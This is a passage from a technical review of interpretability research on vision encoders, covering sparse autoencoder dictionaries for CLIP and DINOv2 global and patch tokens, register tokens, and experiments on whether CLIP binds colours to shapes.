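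Both can be true because the encoder applies a threshold. Suppose images of surfboards score 0.35 on a surfboard feature and captions about surfboards score 0.25. If the encoder keeps only the largest activations and the cutoff is 0.30, the feature appears to respond only to images, although the scores differ by just 0.10. Whether a feature activates for a caption is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction has meaning in text.

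The Matryoshka study provides some further evidence on this, because Zaigrajew and colleagues centred images and captions separately. Their equal-weight SAE trained only on captions left 1.5% of the variance of ImageNet vectors unexplained, and the one trained only on images left 2.6% of the variance of caption vectors unexplained. We would expect this if the gap were mostly a difference between the two means. But these SAEs use so many active directions that they might reconstruct almost any vector, so a test with 20 or 30 active directions would be more convincing.

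To find out how directions for separate modalities still link an image to its caption, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for each pair of directions. For an image x with caption y,

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\,f_j(y)\big]\;(n_i\cdot n_j).$$

The bridge score is high if direction i tends to be active in images whose captions activate direction j, and the two directions are also similar. The dot product of a rebuilt image and its rebuilt caption is $\sum_{i,j} f_i(x)f_j(y)\,n_i\cdot n_j$, so the bridge scores add up to the average similarity of matching pairs, and each score is the contribution of one pair of directions.

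The links are often many-to-many. An image direction for surfboards connects to a cluster of caption directions about surfing, and a caption direction for bananas connects to image directions for bananas on a table, in a hand or cut up. The score does not subtract the similarity that mismatched images and captions would have, so two directions that are active for nearly every input can get a high score without linking any particular content. Subtracting the same quantity computed on shuffled pairs would fix this.

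A text vector and an image direction for the same concept can therefore be close without being the same. Naming image directions by their nearest text vector relies on that closeness. It should work best after centring, which removes the large difference between the image and text means.

### Training CLIP to be sparse from the start

Ordinary CLIP training gives no reason for a concept to line up with a single coordinate. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all image and text vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, since $(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x\cdot y$, so the loss stays the same too. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff et al., 2026) changes this by giving the final vectors many more coordinates and applying a ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero.

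The ReLU makes every term in a dot product zero or positive, so an image and a wrong caption can have a similarity of zero only if they share no active coordinate. The contrastive loss pushes mismatched pairs apart, which encourages different contents to use different coordinates without a separate sparsity penalty. In small trials with 15 million image-text pairs, the ReLU lowered accuracy unless the researchers also enlarged the vectors, and enlarging them without the ReLU didn't help. An explicit sparsity penalty and a Top-K rule both did worse, possibly because they imposed sparsity too early in training.

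Qin and colleagues then trained ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion pairs, with global vectors of 55,296 coordinates. On average, about 365 coordinates (0.66%) are active in the model called Sparse and about 260 (0.47%) in Sparse+. The difference comes from a lower cap on the scale t that multiplies similarities in the contrastive loss.

| Test (%) | Dense baseline | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
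| Mean of six general classification benchmarks | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Mean of six fine-grained benchmarks | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming single objects cropped from COCO | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the right COCO image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right COCO caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity barely reduced classification accuracy, if at all, but it made retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse vectors mainly represent the main subject of a photograph, while COCO captions often mention several things. The opposite results for cropped objects and whole scenes fit this explanation. If it is right, the directions are cleaner partly because the vectors leave out the rest of the scene, which is a serious drawback for a global representation. The enlarged projection also adds 14% to the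 image encoder's parameters, and the researchers leave open whether some of the accuracy comes from this increase.

They measured interpretability with Clarity, the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, computed with the original OpenAI CLIP encoder and averaged over features. On ImageNet, Sparse+ scored 0.559 and an SAE trained on the class token of a CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.519, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The comparison between the two methods is confounded because the SAE explains a smaller model with different training data. A merged "butterfly on purple flowers" feature could also score higher than a pure "butterfly" feature, because Clarity measures how similar the images are in CLIP's embedding space.

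Most features of Sparse+ activate for both images and text, unlike those in the study by Papadimitriou and colleagues. The "dog" feature, for example, responds to photographs, logos and the written word. Shared features fit the training objective, because only coordinates active in both a matching image and its caption can contribute to their similarity. They also let Qin and colleagues name a feature more directly, by the words that activate it most from a list of 98,619, instead of comparing directions.

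Even so, the top words can be misleading. A feature whose images show British money, buildings and food responds mostly to the names of cities. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips, the flower and the fruit of the same plant. Versions of the model saved during training show that this feature first responded to red fruit and unrelated animals, then narrowed to rose hips, and later added the flower. One coordinate changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". A name is therefore valid only for the version of the model in which someone checked it.

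The researchers also connected Sparse+ to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and tried to change its descriptions of 50,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they set the features most associated with the correct label to zero and raised those most associated with another label chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. Changing one or two features at a strength of 2.0 worked well, while stronger changes to more features often produced abnormally long and confused answers. It is unclear from the main description whether the language model receives one pooled vector or a sparse vector for each patch, so the experiment doesn't show that the global vector specifically allows this control.

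### What class labels add to a dictionary

When a researcher already knows which concepts matter, an SAE can use that information during training. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, did this with ImageNet labels, so their method is no longer unsupervised, but it shows what an unsupervised dictionary lacks. Besides the usual directions, the model learns a table M in which $M_{ic}$ is close to 1 if feature i "belongs" to class c. A limit on the total of all entries prevents every feature from belonging to every class. For an image with $\hat k$ active features, the score for class c is

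$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{\hat k}\sum_i p_i(x)\,M_{ic},$$

where $p_i$ is close to 1 for selected features and close to 0 for the others. If 300 of 400 active features belong to "tabby cat", that class scores 0.75. Training lowers the reconstruction error while raising the true class's score relative to the others. The loss affects both the table and the encoder, so the features themselves change to fit the classes.

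On CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, with 16,384 directions and about 380 active per image, the standard version of ClasSAE explained 93.4% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for a BatchTopK SAE. A control with randomly shuffled labels reached 97.7%, so the drop in explained variance comes from fitting real classes, not from the components ClasSAE adds. Choosing the class with the highest score gave 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and a version with an ordinary penalty on total activation reached 79.9%.

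An unsupervised SAE with the same kind of penalty reached 76.0% when the researchers built its table from labels after training, so dictionaries trained without labels already contain much of the class structure. BatchTopK scored only 0.2% in this test, while the very similar Top-K SAE scored 61.1%. This gap suggests that the rule for building the table fails badly for some dictionaries, and that a low score doesn't mean a dictionary lacks information about classes.

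However, labels didn't make the classes easier to capture in a few directions. In a test called targeted probe perturbation, Stępień and colleagues removed the features most associated with one class and measured how selectively this affected a probe for that class.

| Features removed | BatchTopK SAE | ClasSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.082 |
| 200 | 0.266 | 0.471 |
| 600 | 0.051 | 0.513 |

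When the researchers removed 20 features, the unsupervised dictionary did far better than ClasSAE. ClasSAE did better only when they removed hundreds, because it spreads each class over many features. Its loss encourages this by rewarding cases where *all* of an image's active features belong to the correct class. ClasSAE therefore suits someone who wants to erase a class as completely as possible, but not someone looking for a single "tabby cat" direction.

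Stępień and colleagues also trained ClasSAE on DINOv3 patch tokens using only labels for whole images. They show heat maps of features that belong to "Siamese cat" and to a breed of terrier. An image's label applies to all its patches, including those that show the sofa behind the cat, so a sofa feature could belong to the cat class if cats often sit on sofas. Examples from two classes aren't enough to determine how often this happens, and Stępień and colleagues don't compare patch tokens with DINOv3's class token.

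None of these studies trained a dictionary on DINOv2's class token alone. An SAE needs no text encoder, so the method would work on that token without changes, but naming the directions would require labelled images or a learned map into CLIP's space, like the one Balasubramanian and colleagues used. The results for CLIP might not carry over, because the two models' losses act on the class token so differently.

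## Concepts learned without labels from individual tokens

An SAE can also learn its dictionary from all the tokens of an image instead of one global vector, which gives it far more training data. A ViT-B/16 produces 197 vectors per photograph, so a million photographs yield 197 million samples, although neighbouring patches are often so similar that the samples are far from independent. Every patch has its own activation for each direction, so each direction also has a map of its activations across the image. However, describing the image as a whole requires a method for combining the activations of the 197 tokens.

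### From patch activations to an image

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchSAE, an early SAE of this kind, trained on ImageNet photographs. PatchSAE takes the class token and all 196 patch tokens from layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16, the last layer whose patch tokens still influence the class token. Its dictionary has 49,152 directions, and training uses the usual penalty on total activation.

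PatchSAE's training loss is an average over 197 tokens, so the class token accounts for only 1/197 of it, or about 0.5%. PatchSAE is therefore mostly a dictionary for patch tokens. Its directions could describe the class token poorly without raising the loss much.

Write $h_j[s]$ for the activation of direction s on token j. These activations form the direction's map. To get a value for the image, Lim and colleagues count the tokens on which the direction is active:

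$$a[s]=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_j[s]>\tau\big),$$

where τ is a small threshold. Adding these counts over all images of a class shows which directions the class shares.

The count ignores how strong each activation is. A "ball" direction that is very active on one patch scores 1, while a "grass" direction that barely exceeds τ on 150 patches scores 150. Ranking directions by this count therefore favours large things, much as averaging patch tokens does. A small object can still be detected if its direction stays at zero everywhere else, but this requires very few false activations. If each of the 196 patches had an independent 1% chance of a false activation, 86% of images without a ball would still contain at least one "ball" patch.

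Lim and colleagues illustrate the maps with two pictures of hens in different settings. One direction highlights the hen in both, while others highlight something only one picture contains, such as a net. Another direction responds to the printed word "MILK". They also counted the ImageNet classes that activate each direction. Directions that respond to few classes tend to represent a specific kind of object, while interpretable directions that respond to many often represent a style. Many directions that were rarely and weakly active had no clear meaning.

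### Making dictionaries repeatable

Two training runs on the same vectors can produce quite different dictionaries, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found for SigLIP 2's global vectors. This is a serious problem for comparing global vectors with tokens, since differences between a dictionary trained on class tokens and one trained on patch tokens might come only from the random seeds.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses the instability by restricting the directions an SAE can learn. Each direction has to be a weighted average of real token vectors:

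$$D=SC,\qquad S_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j S_{ij}=1,$$

where the rows of D are the dictionary directions and the rows of C are real tokens or averages of similar tokens. In an ordinary SAE, a rarely used direction can end up almost anywhere without raising the loss much. Here it has to stay among the data. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows small departures from the weighted averages. On photographs of rabbits, it found separate directions for the ears, face, body and paws, which was more detailed than what a plain Top-K SAE found.

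Some of the added stability may come from C itself. If two runs use the same C, their directions are limited to the same region, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the directions are properties of the encoder. Recomputing C from different photographs for each run would be a stricter test.

The restriction can also exclude directions for attributes. Suppose the tokens are $d$ (dog), $s$ (street), $d+u$ (wet dog) and $s+u$ (wet street). Every weighted average of these four vectors contains one unit of dog and street in total, so none points in the pure "wet" direction $u$. The nearest is $u+(d+s)/2$. Subtracting the average token beforehand solves the problem in this example, because that vector becomes $u/2$. A difference of class means gives $u$ directly.

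### 32,000 directions in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this restriction to build a dictionary for DINOv2-Base with four registers. For a 224 × 224 image, the model produces 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, a class token and the registers. The researchers collected these tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images, grouped them into 128,000 clusters, and used the cluster centres as C. The SAE has 32,000 directions, about eight of which are active per token, and explains over 88% of the variance.

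Eight active directions per patch is few compared with the up to 64 that one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAEs used to explain 83% of the variance in CLIP's global vectors. A patch may need fewer directions because it contains less than a whole scene. But the encoders differ, and the DINOv2 dictionary is five times as large, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To find out whether directions are specific to certain tokens, Fel and colleagues averaged each direction's activation at each of the 261 token positions over all images. They call the result the direction's footprint. If $p_t$ is the share of the footprint at position t, its entropy is

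$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_t\ln p_t .$$

A direction that activates only on the class token has an entropy of 0. One that activates equally on the four registers and nowhere else has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and one that activates equally at all positions has an entropy of ln 261 ≈ 5.56.

Most directions had high entropy, so Fel and colleagues conclude that most are not specific to particular tokens. High entropy shows that a direction isn't tied to one part of the image, but it is weak evidence that the direction also activates on the class token. A direction that activates equally on all 256 patch positions and never on the class token or registers has an entropy of ln 256 ≈ 5.55, which is almost the maximum.

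Counting the directions that activate on only one type of token gives better evidence of sharing. Only one direction is exclusive to the class token. It activates for every image and seems to reflect the class token's position embedding, so it identifies the token and carries no information about the photograph. Any image information that the dictionary captures in the class token must therefore use directions that also activate on patches or registers. The amount it captures is uncertain because the 88% figure covers all 261 tokens together, so the SAE could reach it even if it reconstructed the class token badly.

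Hundreds of directions activate only on registers. They seem to represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style, based on the images that activate them most. The number of training samples doesn't easily explain the contrast with the class token, since there are only four times as many register tokens as class tokens. In a model with registers, an analysis of only the class token and patch tokens would miss these directions. It might still find the same properties, because the class token could represent motion blur, for example, through a combination of other directions.

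### Shared directions in dissimilar tokens

Marouani and colleagues measured a separation between class and patch tokens in DINOv2, which may seem to conflict with a shared dictionary. The normalisation before attention makes the two types dissimilar, and attention then makes them more similar again. The separation is strongest in the first blocks and near the end of the network.

The two findings are compatible, because dissimilar vectors can share a concept direction. Let $c$, $p$ and $d$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $c$ marks class tokens, $p$ marks patch tokens and $d$ represents "dog". The class token $3c+d$ and the patch token $3p+d$ have a cosine of only 0.1, even though both contain the same "dog" vector $d$. If $p$ were $-c$, the cosine would be −0.8, and both tokens would still share the "dog" direction.

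Normalisation doesn't have to change this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a token's coordinates, by which normalisation divides, and let γ hold the learned scale for each coordinate. If "dog" adds $d$ to either type of token before normalisation, and $s$ stays about the same, it afterwards adds

$$\gamma\odot\big(d-\bar d\,\big)/s ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the coordinates of $d$ and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The length of this vector depends on the token through $s$, but its direction does not. Normalisation can therefore push class and patch tokens apart while leaving a shared concept direction intact.

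Class and patch tokens don't seem to benefit from identical treatment. Marouani and colleagues trained a large DINOv2 model with separate normalisation weights for each type, which increased the parameter count by only 0.05%. Average segmentation rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4 to 85.1%. Separating the weights in other layers too increased the segmentation gain to as much as 2.2 points. These results suggest that shared weights are a compromise between the two types, but they don't show whether "dog" has the same direction in both. Testing that would require subtracting each type's average, fitting the direction separately to each type, and measuring the angle between the two directions.

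### Directions that activate away from the object

Fel and colleagues also looked for the directions that matter most to a linear classifier. For rabbits, foxes, cats and many other ImageNet classes, the few most important directions included one that is active across the background but not on the animal, which they call an "Elsewhere" concept. This direction becomes inactive when the animal is removed from the picture, so it is not a background detector.

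To confirm this, they hid random parts of each image, recorded the direction's activation, and averaged it over the trials in which a given part remained visible. With 8,000 trials per explanation, the animal mattered most for the activation, even though the activation itself was elsewhere. A patch token's activation map therefore shows where the network stores information, which may be far from the pixels it came from. An Elsewhere direction would completely fail the usual test of spatial grounding, although it is a good sign that a rabbit is present.

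Fel and colleagues interpret these directions as a kind of negation, meaning roughly "a rabbit exists, but not here". A simpler explanation may be that the SAE activates only about eight directions per token. For a token on the rabbit, those might all be directions for ears, fur and eyes, leaving none for a general direction that means "rabbit in this picture". Comparing the raw dot products on and off the rabbit would help distinguish the two explanations, because dot products don't depend on which directions the SAE selects.

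The importance ranking also favours directions that are active over a large area, because the score multiplies a direction's average activation over tokens by its alignment with the classifier's weights. If a rabbit fills 20 of 256 patches, a rabbit-ear direction has to be very active on a few of them to match the average activation of a direction that is weakly active on the other 236. For segmentation, the same kind of score selected quite different directions, and all of the top 50 activated along the edges of objects.

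### Regions around prototypes

Fel and colleagues doubt that linear directions are the best description of DINOv2's tokens. Some of their evidence is that the dictionary's directions are clustered rather than evenly spread. This is partly due to the archetypal restriction, which keeps every direction among the real tokens, and those aren't evenly spread either. They also found pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. These pairs are weaker evidence against the linear view, because an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two entries for an axis that a linear probe would represent with one.

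Their alternative is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It divides a large set of prototypes, called archetypes, into groups such as animals, colours and textures. A token uses a few of these groups, takes a weighted average within each, and adds the averages:

$$x=\sum_{i\in G}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j z_{ij}=1 .$$

Here G is the set of groups in use and $a_{ij}$ is archetype j of group i. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, 70% "brown" and 30% "white" among colours, and "fluffy" among textures. Since the weights in a group sum to one, the group's contribution stays within a bounded region whose corners are its archetypes. A concept is one of these corners or the region around it.

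Archetypes differ most clearly from linear directions for intermediate concepts. Suppose light brown lies halfway between the "brown" and "white" archetypes. Its dot product with any direction is the average of the dot products for brown and white, so no direction can score it higher than both. A corner such as "brown" always has a direction that scores it highest, but adding enough of that direction to a token moves the token past the corner, into a part of the space where no real token lies.

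Attention provides some theoretical support for the hypothesis. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the network adds these outputs together. Fel and colleagues prove that this gives a sum of bounded regions. However, the value vectors depend on the image, so the regions do too. The hypothesis is only useful for finding concepts if many images share the same archetypes, which the proof doesn't imply. DINOv2's training is a more specific reason to expect shared archetypes, because the image-level and patch-level losses each use around 128,000 prototypes, though an MLP sits between the tokens and these prototypes.

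The experimental evidence, which Fel and colleagues describe as preliminary, has similar gaps. In one test, a straight line between two tokens quickly moved away from all real tokens, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. But a path through real tokens will stay close to them whatever shape the data has. The straight-line result even counts against a simple form of the hypothesis. If two tokens use the same groups, their midpoint is also a valid combination of archetypes, so a straight line between them should stay inside the region. The result fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different groups, or if real tokens fill the region unevenly.

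In another test, they fitted archetypes to the tokens of a single image, and about ten were enough to match the SAE's reconstruction error. They consider this striking because weighted averages are so restrictive. But all weighted averages of ten points lie in a nine-dimensional flat space, and principal component analysis finds the best such space for any set of vectors, so nine components plus the mean must do at least as well. The result shows that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions, but not that they lie between archetypes. The SAE also had to use the same dictionary for all images, while the archetypes were fitted separately to each one.

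They also found that archetypes tend to activate in groups, which fits the hypothesis but would also happen if concepts occurred together in photographs.

If the hypothesis is right, the tokens of one layer may not be enough to identify the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments. A researcher who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the model uses two groups of three archetypes or three simple scales. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve the ambiguity. The problem also applies to class tokens, because they pass through the same attention layers.

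### Patch tokens that store global information

Some patch tokens carry little information about their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths), which tend to appear over uniform background. The researchers trained a classifier to predict an image's class from a single patch token, chosen at random from each image's tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. High-norm tokens gave much higher accuracy than ordinary ones, even though they contained less information about their own patch.

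Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn which patches are redundant and reuse their tokens to store global information. They introduced registers to prevent this. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and reports that registers added to a trained model, without retraining, work about as well as trained ones.

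High-norm tokens can distort a dictionary that is supposed to represent local content. Suppose 6 of 256 patch tokens have length 10 and the rest have length 1. The six account for 600 of the total squared length of 850, or 71%. Because an SAE minimises squared error, it will use much of its dictionary to describe these six tokens unless the researcher rescales them. High-norm tokens can also make concept maps misleading. If one over the sky represents "dog" more strongly than the tokens on the dog do, the highest-scoring patch is in the sky.

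Registers reduce this problem, but *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that global and local features may no longer align when the global information comes from registers instead of patches. A direction found in the class token would then be harder to locate in the image.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, examined what the two kinds of token represent in DINOv2-Small, with and without registers. They divided the tokens at layer 8 into registers, high-norm patch tokens and ordinary patch tokens. They report results for an SAE trained only on registers, one trained only on high-norm tokens, and one for each model trained on all its tokens. They report none for an SAE trained only on ordinary patch tokens, which would have been the natural baseline.

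A vision-language model described the image patches that activated each feature most. According to these descriptions, register features represented high-level concepts, while high-norm features represented background and texture. Varma and colleagues infer that high-norm tokens store texture. But these tokens usually sit over plain background, so a description of the pixels beneath them will mention background whatever the tokens contain. The classifier test by Darcet and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the token itself. Registers pose a different problem because they have no pixels beneath them to describe. As a check, Varma and colleagues mapped the activations into CLIP's space and found a similar division. This is better evidence, but they give no numerical score for it.

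It is also unclear whether the selected tokens are real outliers. The researchers labelled the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms as outliers, the rate that Darcet and colleagues reported. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses a similar rule, the top 2% in each model. Such a rule labels some tokens as outliers even in a model where none are unusual. Darcet and colleagues attribute high-norm outliers to large models, so the smallest DINOv2 may have few real ones to study.

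To measure the features' effect, Varma and colleagues set either the five most active or the five least active features to zero and recorded how much the cosine similarity of the model's later representations fell.

| SAE | Drop, five most active removed | Drop, five least active removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm tokens only | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
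| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

They conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. But removing the least active register features reduces stability almost as much as removing the most active ones, so most of the drop has little to do with which concepts the features represent. Some of the drop may come from replacing registers with their SAE reconstructions, which have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. Measuring the drop with reconstructed registers but no features removed would show how large this effect is.

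Varma and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on replacing whole registers with their average. Replacing one register had almost no effect (a drop of about 0.01), but replacing a second brought the drop to about 0.50. With two replaced, the same five SAE features became the most active whatever the image showed. They infer that registers stabilise the computation and that the model can do without one of the four. If so, registers would matter without their individual directions mattering. The study doesn't compare registers or their individual directions with directions in the class token.

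### Labelling image tokens with a language model's dictionary

The features in a token dictionary for DINOv2 have no names. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SAEs that other researchers had already trained on a language model's text activations, with features they had labelled. The paper's method, VISTA, freezes the language model and a vision encoder and learns a linear map between them, so that each image token becomes an input to the language model. VISTA trains the map to help the model answer questions about images, and adds a penalty when the text SAEs can't reconstruct the image tokens in the first five layers.

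The researchers then took the three most active features at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the penalty roughly tripled the share of images with a match, to 0.63 on photographs and 0.58 on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar styles.

To test spatial grounding, they used 380 COCO images and kept only features whose labels named an object in the image. They checked whether the token with each feature's highest activation was inside the object's bounding box. I-JEPA, the third encoder in the comparison, has no class token and learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

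| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

DINOv2 is the most accurate with every language model. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's patch-level loss, which CLIP lacks. This explanation is plausible and fits Kang and colleagues' finding that an object's name tends to have low similarity with CLIP's tokens for that object. The DINOv2 model had no registers, so it may have had high-norm tokens, but if it did, they didn't prevent accurate localisation.

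However, the scores also depend on the language model. CLIP's accuracy more than triples when Gemma-2-9B replaces Gemma-2-2B, even though CLIP's patch tokens stay the same, so those tokens must already have contained some of the location information that seemed to be missing. It is also unclear how 0.201 compares with chance. The probability that a randomly chosen token is correct equals the fraction of the image covered by the boxes, which may be substantial for large objects.

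VISTA also roughly compares an SAE trained on CLIP's global vectors with PatchSAE as tools for changing what a multimodal model describes. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove or replace one object in each of 100 images. They counted an edit as clean if the new description left out or replaced the object without inventing other details. The global SAE was better at removal, with 11 clean removals and another 84 with invented details, compared with 5 and 55 for PatchSAE. PatchSAE's patch-level directions were better at replacement, with 34 clean replacements compared with 8 for the global SAE.

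VISTA with DINOv2 did better than both, with 47 clean removals and 59 clean replacements. But it changes the image tokens inside the language model, while the two CLIP methods change them inside the vision encoder. VISTA with CLIP had only 18 clean removals and 7 clean replacements, so its advantage depends heavily on DINOv2.

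## Experiments on scenes with several objects

An encoder that only adds one vector each for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" can't represent binding, because a red cube next to a blue sphere gets the same sum as a blue cube next to a red sphere. Tests of binding therefore use scenes with at least two objects.

A model can fail a binding test for quite different reasons, and small examples make them easier to keep apart.

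In the plain sum above, the two scenes have the same vector, so the vector doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires either a different encoder or using the token-level representations.

*The information is present, but not along one fixed direction.* Suppose the encoder adds "red on the left", "cube on the left", "blue on the right" and "sphere on the right". Every arrangement now has its own vector. But let $S(\text{left},\text{right})$ be the dot product of a scene with any direction $w$. Each score is a sum of four terms, one for each attribute on each side, so

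$$S(\text{red cube},\text{blue sphere})+S(\text{blue sphere},\text{red cube})=S(\text{blue cube},\text{red sphere})+S(\text{red sphere},\text{blue cube}).$$

Only the two scenes on the left side of the equation contain a red cube. No $w$ can score both of them above both scenes on the right, although a small MLP could tell the two pairs apart.

*The information is present but misaligned with text.* Suppose the two images have vectors $m+p$ and $m-p$ and their captions have vectors $m+q$ and $m-q$, with $m$, $p$ and $q$ all at right angles. A probe along $p$ separates the images. But the dot product of either image with either caption is $m\cdot m$, so matching by similarity does no better than chance. A linear map that turns $q$ into $p$ would fix the matching without changing the image encoder.

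### Choosing between captions

For an early controlled test in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP chose one of five labels for each image, based on the similarity between the global image vector and each text vector. With one object in the image, it chose the right label 92 to 98% of the time.

With two objects, the wrong labels included two that paired one object's colour with the other's shape. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, if the right label was "red cube", the wrong ones included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". Accuracy fell to between 7 and 31%, depending on which combinations of colour and shape the images showed. In the set with 31% accuracy, over 98% of the wrong answers had either the right colour or the right shape. A model that recognised every colour and shape but guessed among these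 three labels would score about 33%.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87% on the combinations used in training, but accuracy on held-out combinations fell to 0.25%. Lewis and colleagues concluded that CLIP's representation of the visual world is poorly suited to composing meanings. They also trained a model that represents each adjective as a matrix and each noun as a vector, and fitted its phrase vectors to CLIP's frozen image vectors. This model scored 99.4% on the training combinations and 0.08% on the held-out ones. The training score suggests, contrary to their conclusion, that the frozen vectors did contain directions for combinations such as "blue cube". But only 14 labels were ever correct in training, so the model may have partly learned which labels to rule out.

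Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, object to labels that describe only one of two objects. They argue that "yellow cube" fits a scene with a yellow sphere and a red cube better than "yellow sphere" does, because it mentions an attribute of each object. This argument is strange, because a model that binds colours to shapes would not match "yellow cube" to anything in the scene. Their test avoids the dispute by comparing captions that describe both objects, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". CLIP still did little better than chance on these captions.

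### Reading colours from the image vector

Koishigarina and colleagues then tested CLIP's image vector without using text. For each kind of object, such as a cube, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the vector. They used rendered images from CLEVR, which contains simple solids, and from two PUG sets, which contain animals with unusual colours or surfaces. The encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14. A matrix they later fitted to its vectors is 768 × 768, which matches the 768 entries of the projected global vector, so these results are for that vector and not for the patch tokens.

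| Dataset | Right caption out of two | Colour probe, if the vector only listed the colours (calculated) | Colour probe on CLIP's image vector | Right caption after a linear map of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The study's baseline is the chance of guessing one colour out of eight (0.12). The calculated column is stricter because a vector that lists the colours without binding them to objects still narrows the choice to two. On CLEVR, both objects have the same colour in an eighth of the scenes, so guessing from such a list gives 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 0.56. Probes on CLIP's vectors score far higher. The researchers also trained an encoder from scratch to list the colours in a scene without binding them to objects, and probes on its image vectors reached 0.66.

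PUG:SPAR is the weakest of the three tests because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-covered and the one on the right is always red or stone, so a probe can infer the attribute from the side. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, with 12 animals and eight colours that can appear on either side. The PUG:SPARE result also shows that the left-right code from the start of this section can't be the full explanation, since a linear probe for the cube's colour would fail on that code for the same reason as a "red cube" direction.

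The test scenes contained pairs of objects that did not appear together in training. For example, a red cube might appear with a blue sphere only in the test set, but the training scenes included red cubes with other objects. The results therefore show that CLIP's global vector has usable directions for combinations of colour and object that appeared in training. The experiment did not test whether a probe trained only on red spheres and blue cubes could recognise a red cube.

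As the number of solids in a scene rose from two to ten, the accuracy of image probes for binding fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while that of probes on text vectors stayed above 0.8. Some of the decline comes from the scoring, because an answer counts as correct only if it gets the colours of all the solids of a given shape right, and a scene with ten solids has three or four of each shape on average.

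Another experiment used a visual search task from psychology. Each image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contain one red sphere. Linear classifiers, trained on 800 images for each number of objects, detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. CLIP with captions and an untrained CLIP both stayed at chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, since every image contains red things and spheres. But the task could be solved without binding if the vector adds up the amount of each property in the scene. Without the red sphere, a scene contains exactly as many red things as cubes, and with it there is one more red thing, so a direction for "red minus cube" would detect the red sphere. That would require picking up a difference of one object in a scene of 35, so binding may well be the better explanation.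 Adding a few cubes of other colours, and varying how many, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Turning the text towards the image

If the image vector contains the binding and so does the text vector, the failure must lie in how the two match. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by fitting one matrix $A$ and scoring pairs by

$$f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot A\,f_{\text{text}}(y)$$

in place of the plain dot product. They trained $A$ on correct captions and on captions with the attributes swapped, while both encoders stayed frozen. The last column of the table shows the effect, which is nearly as large as that of retraining CLIP.

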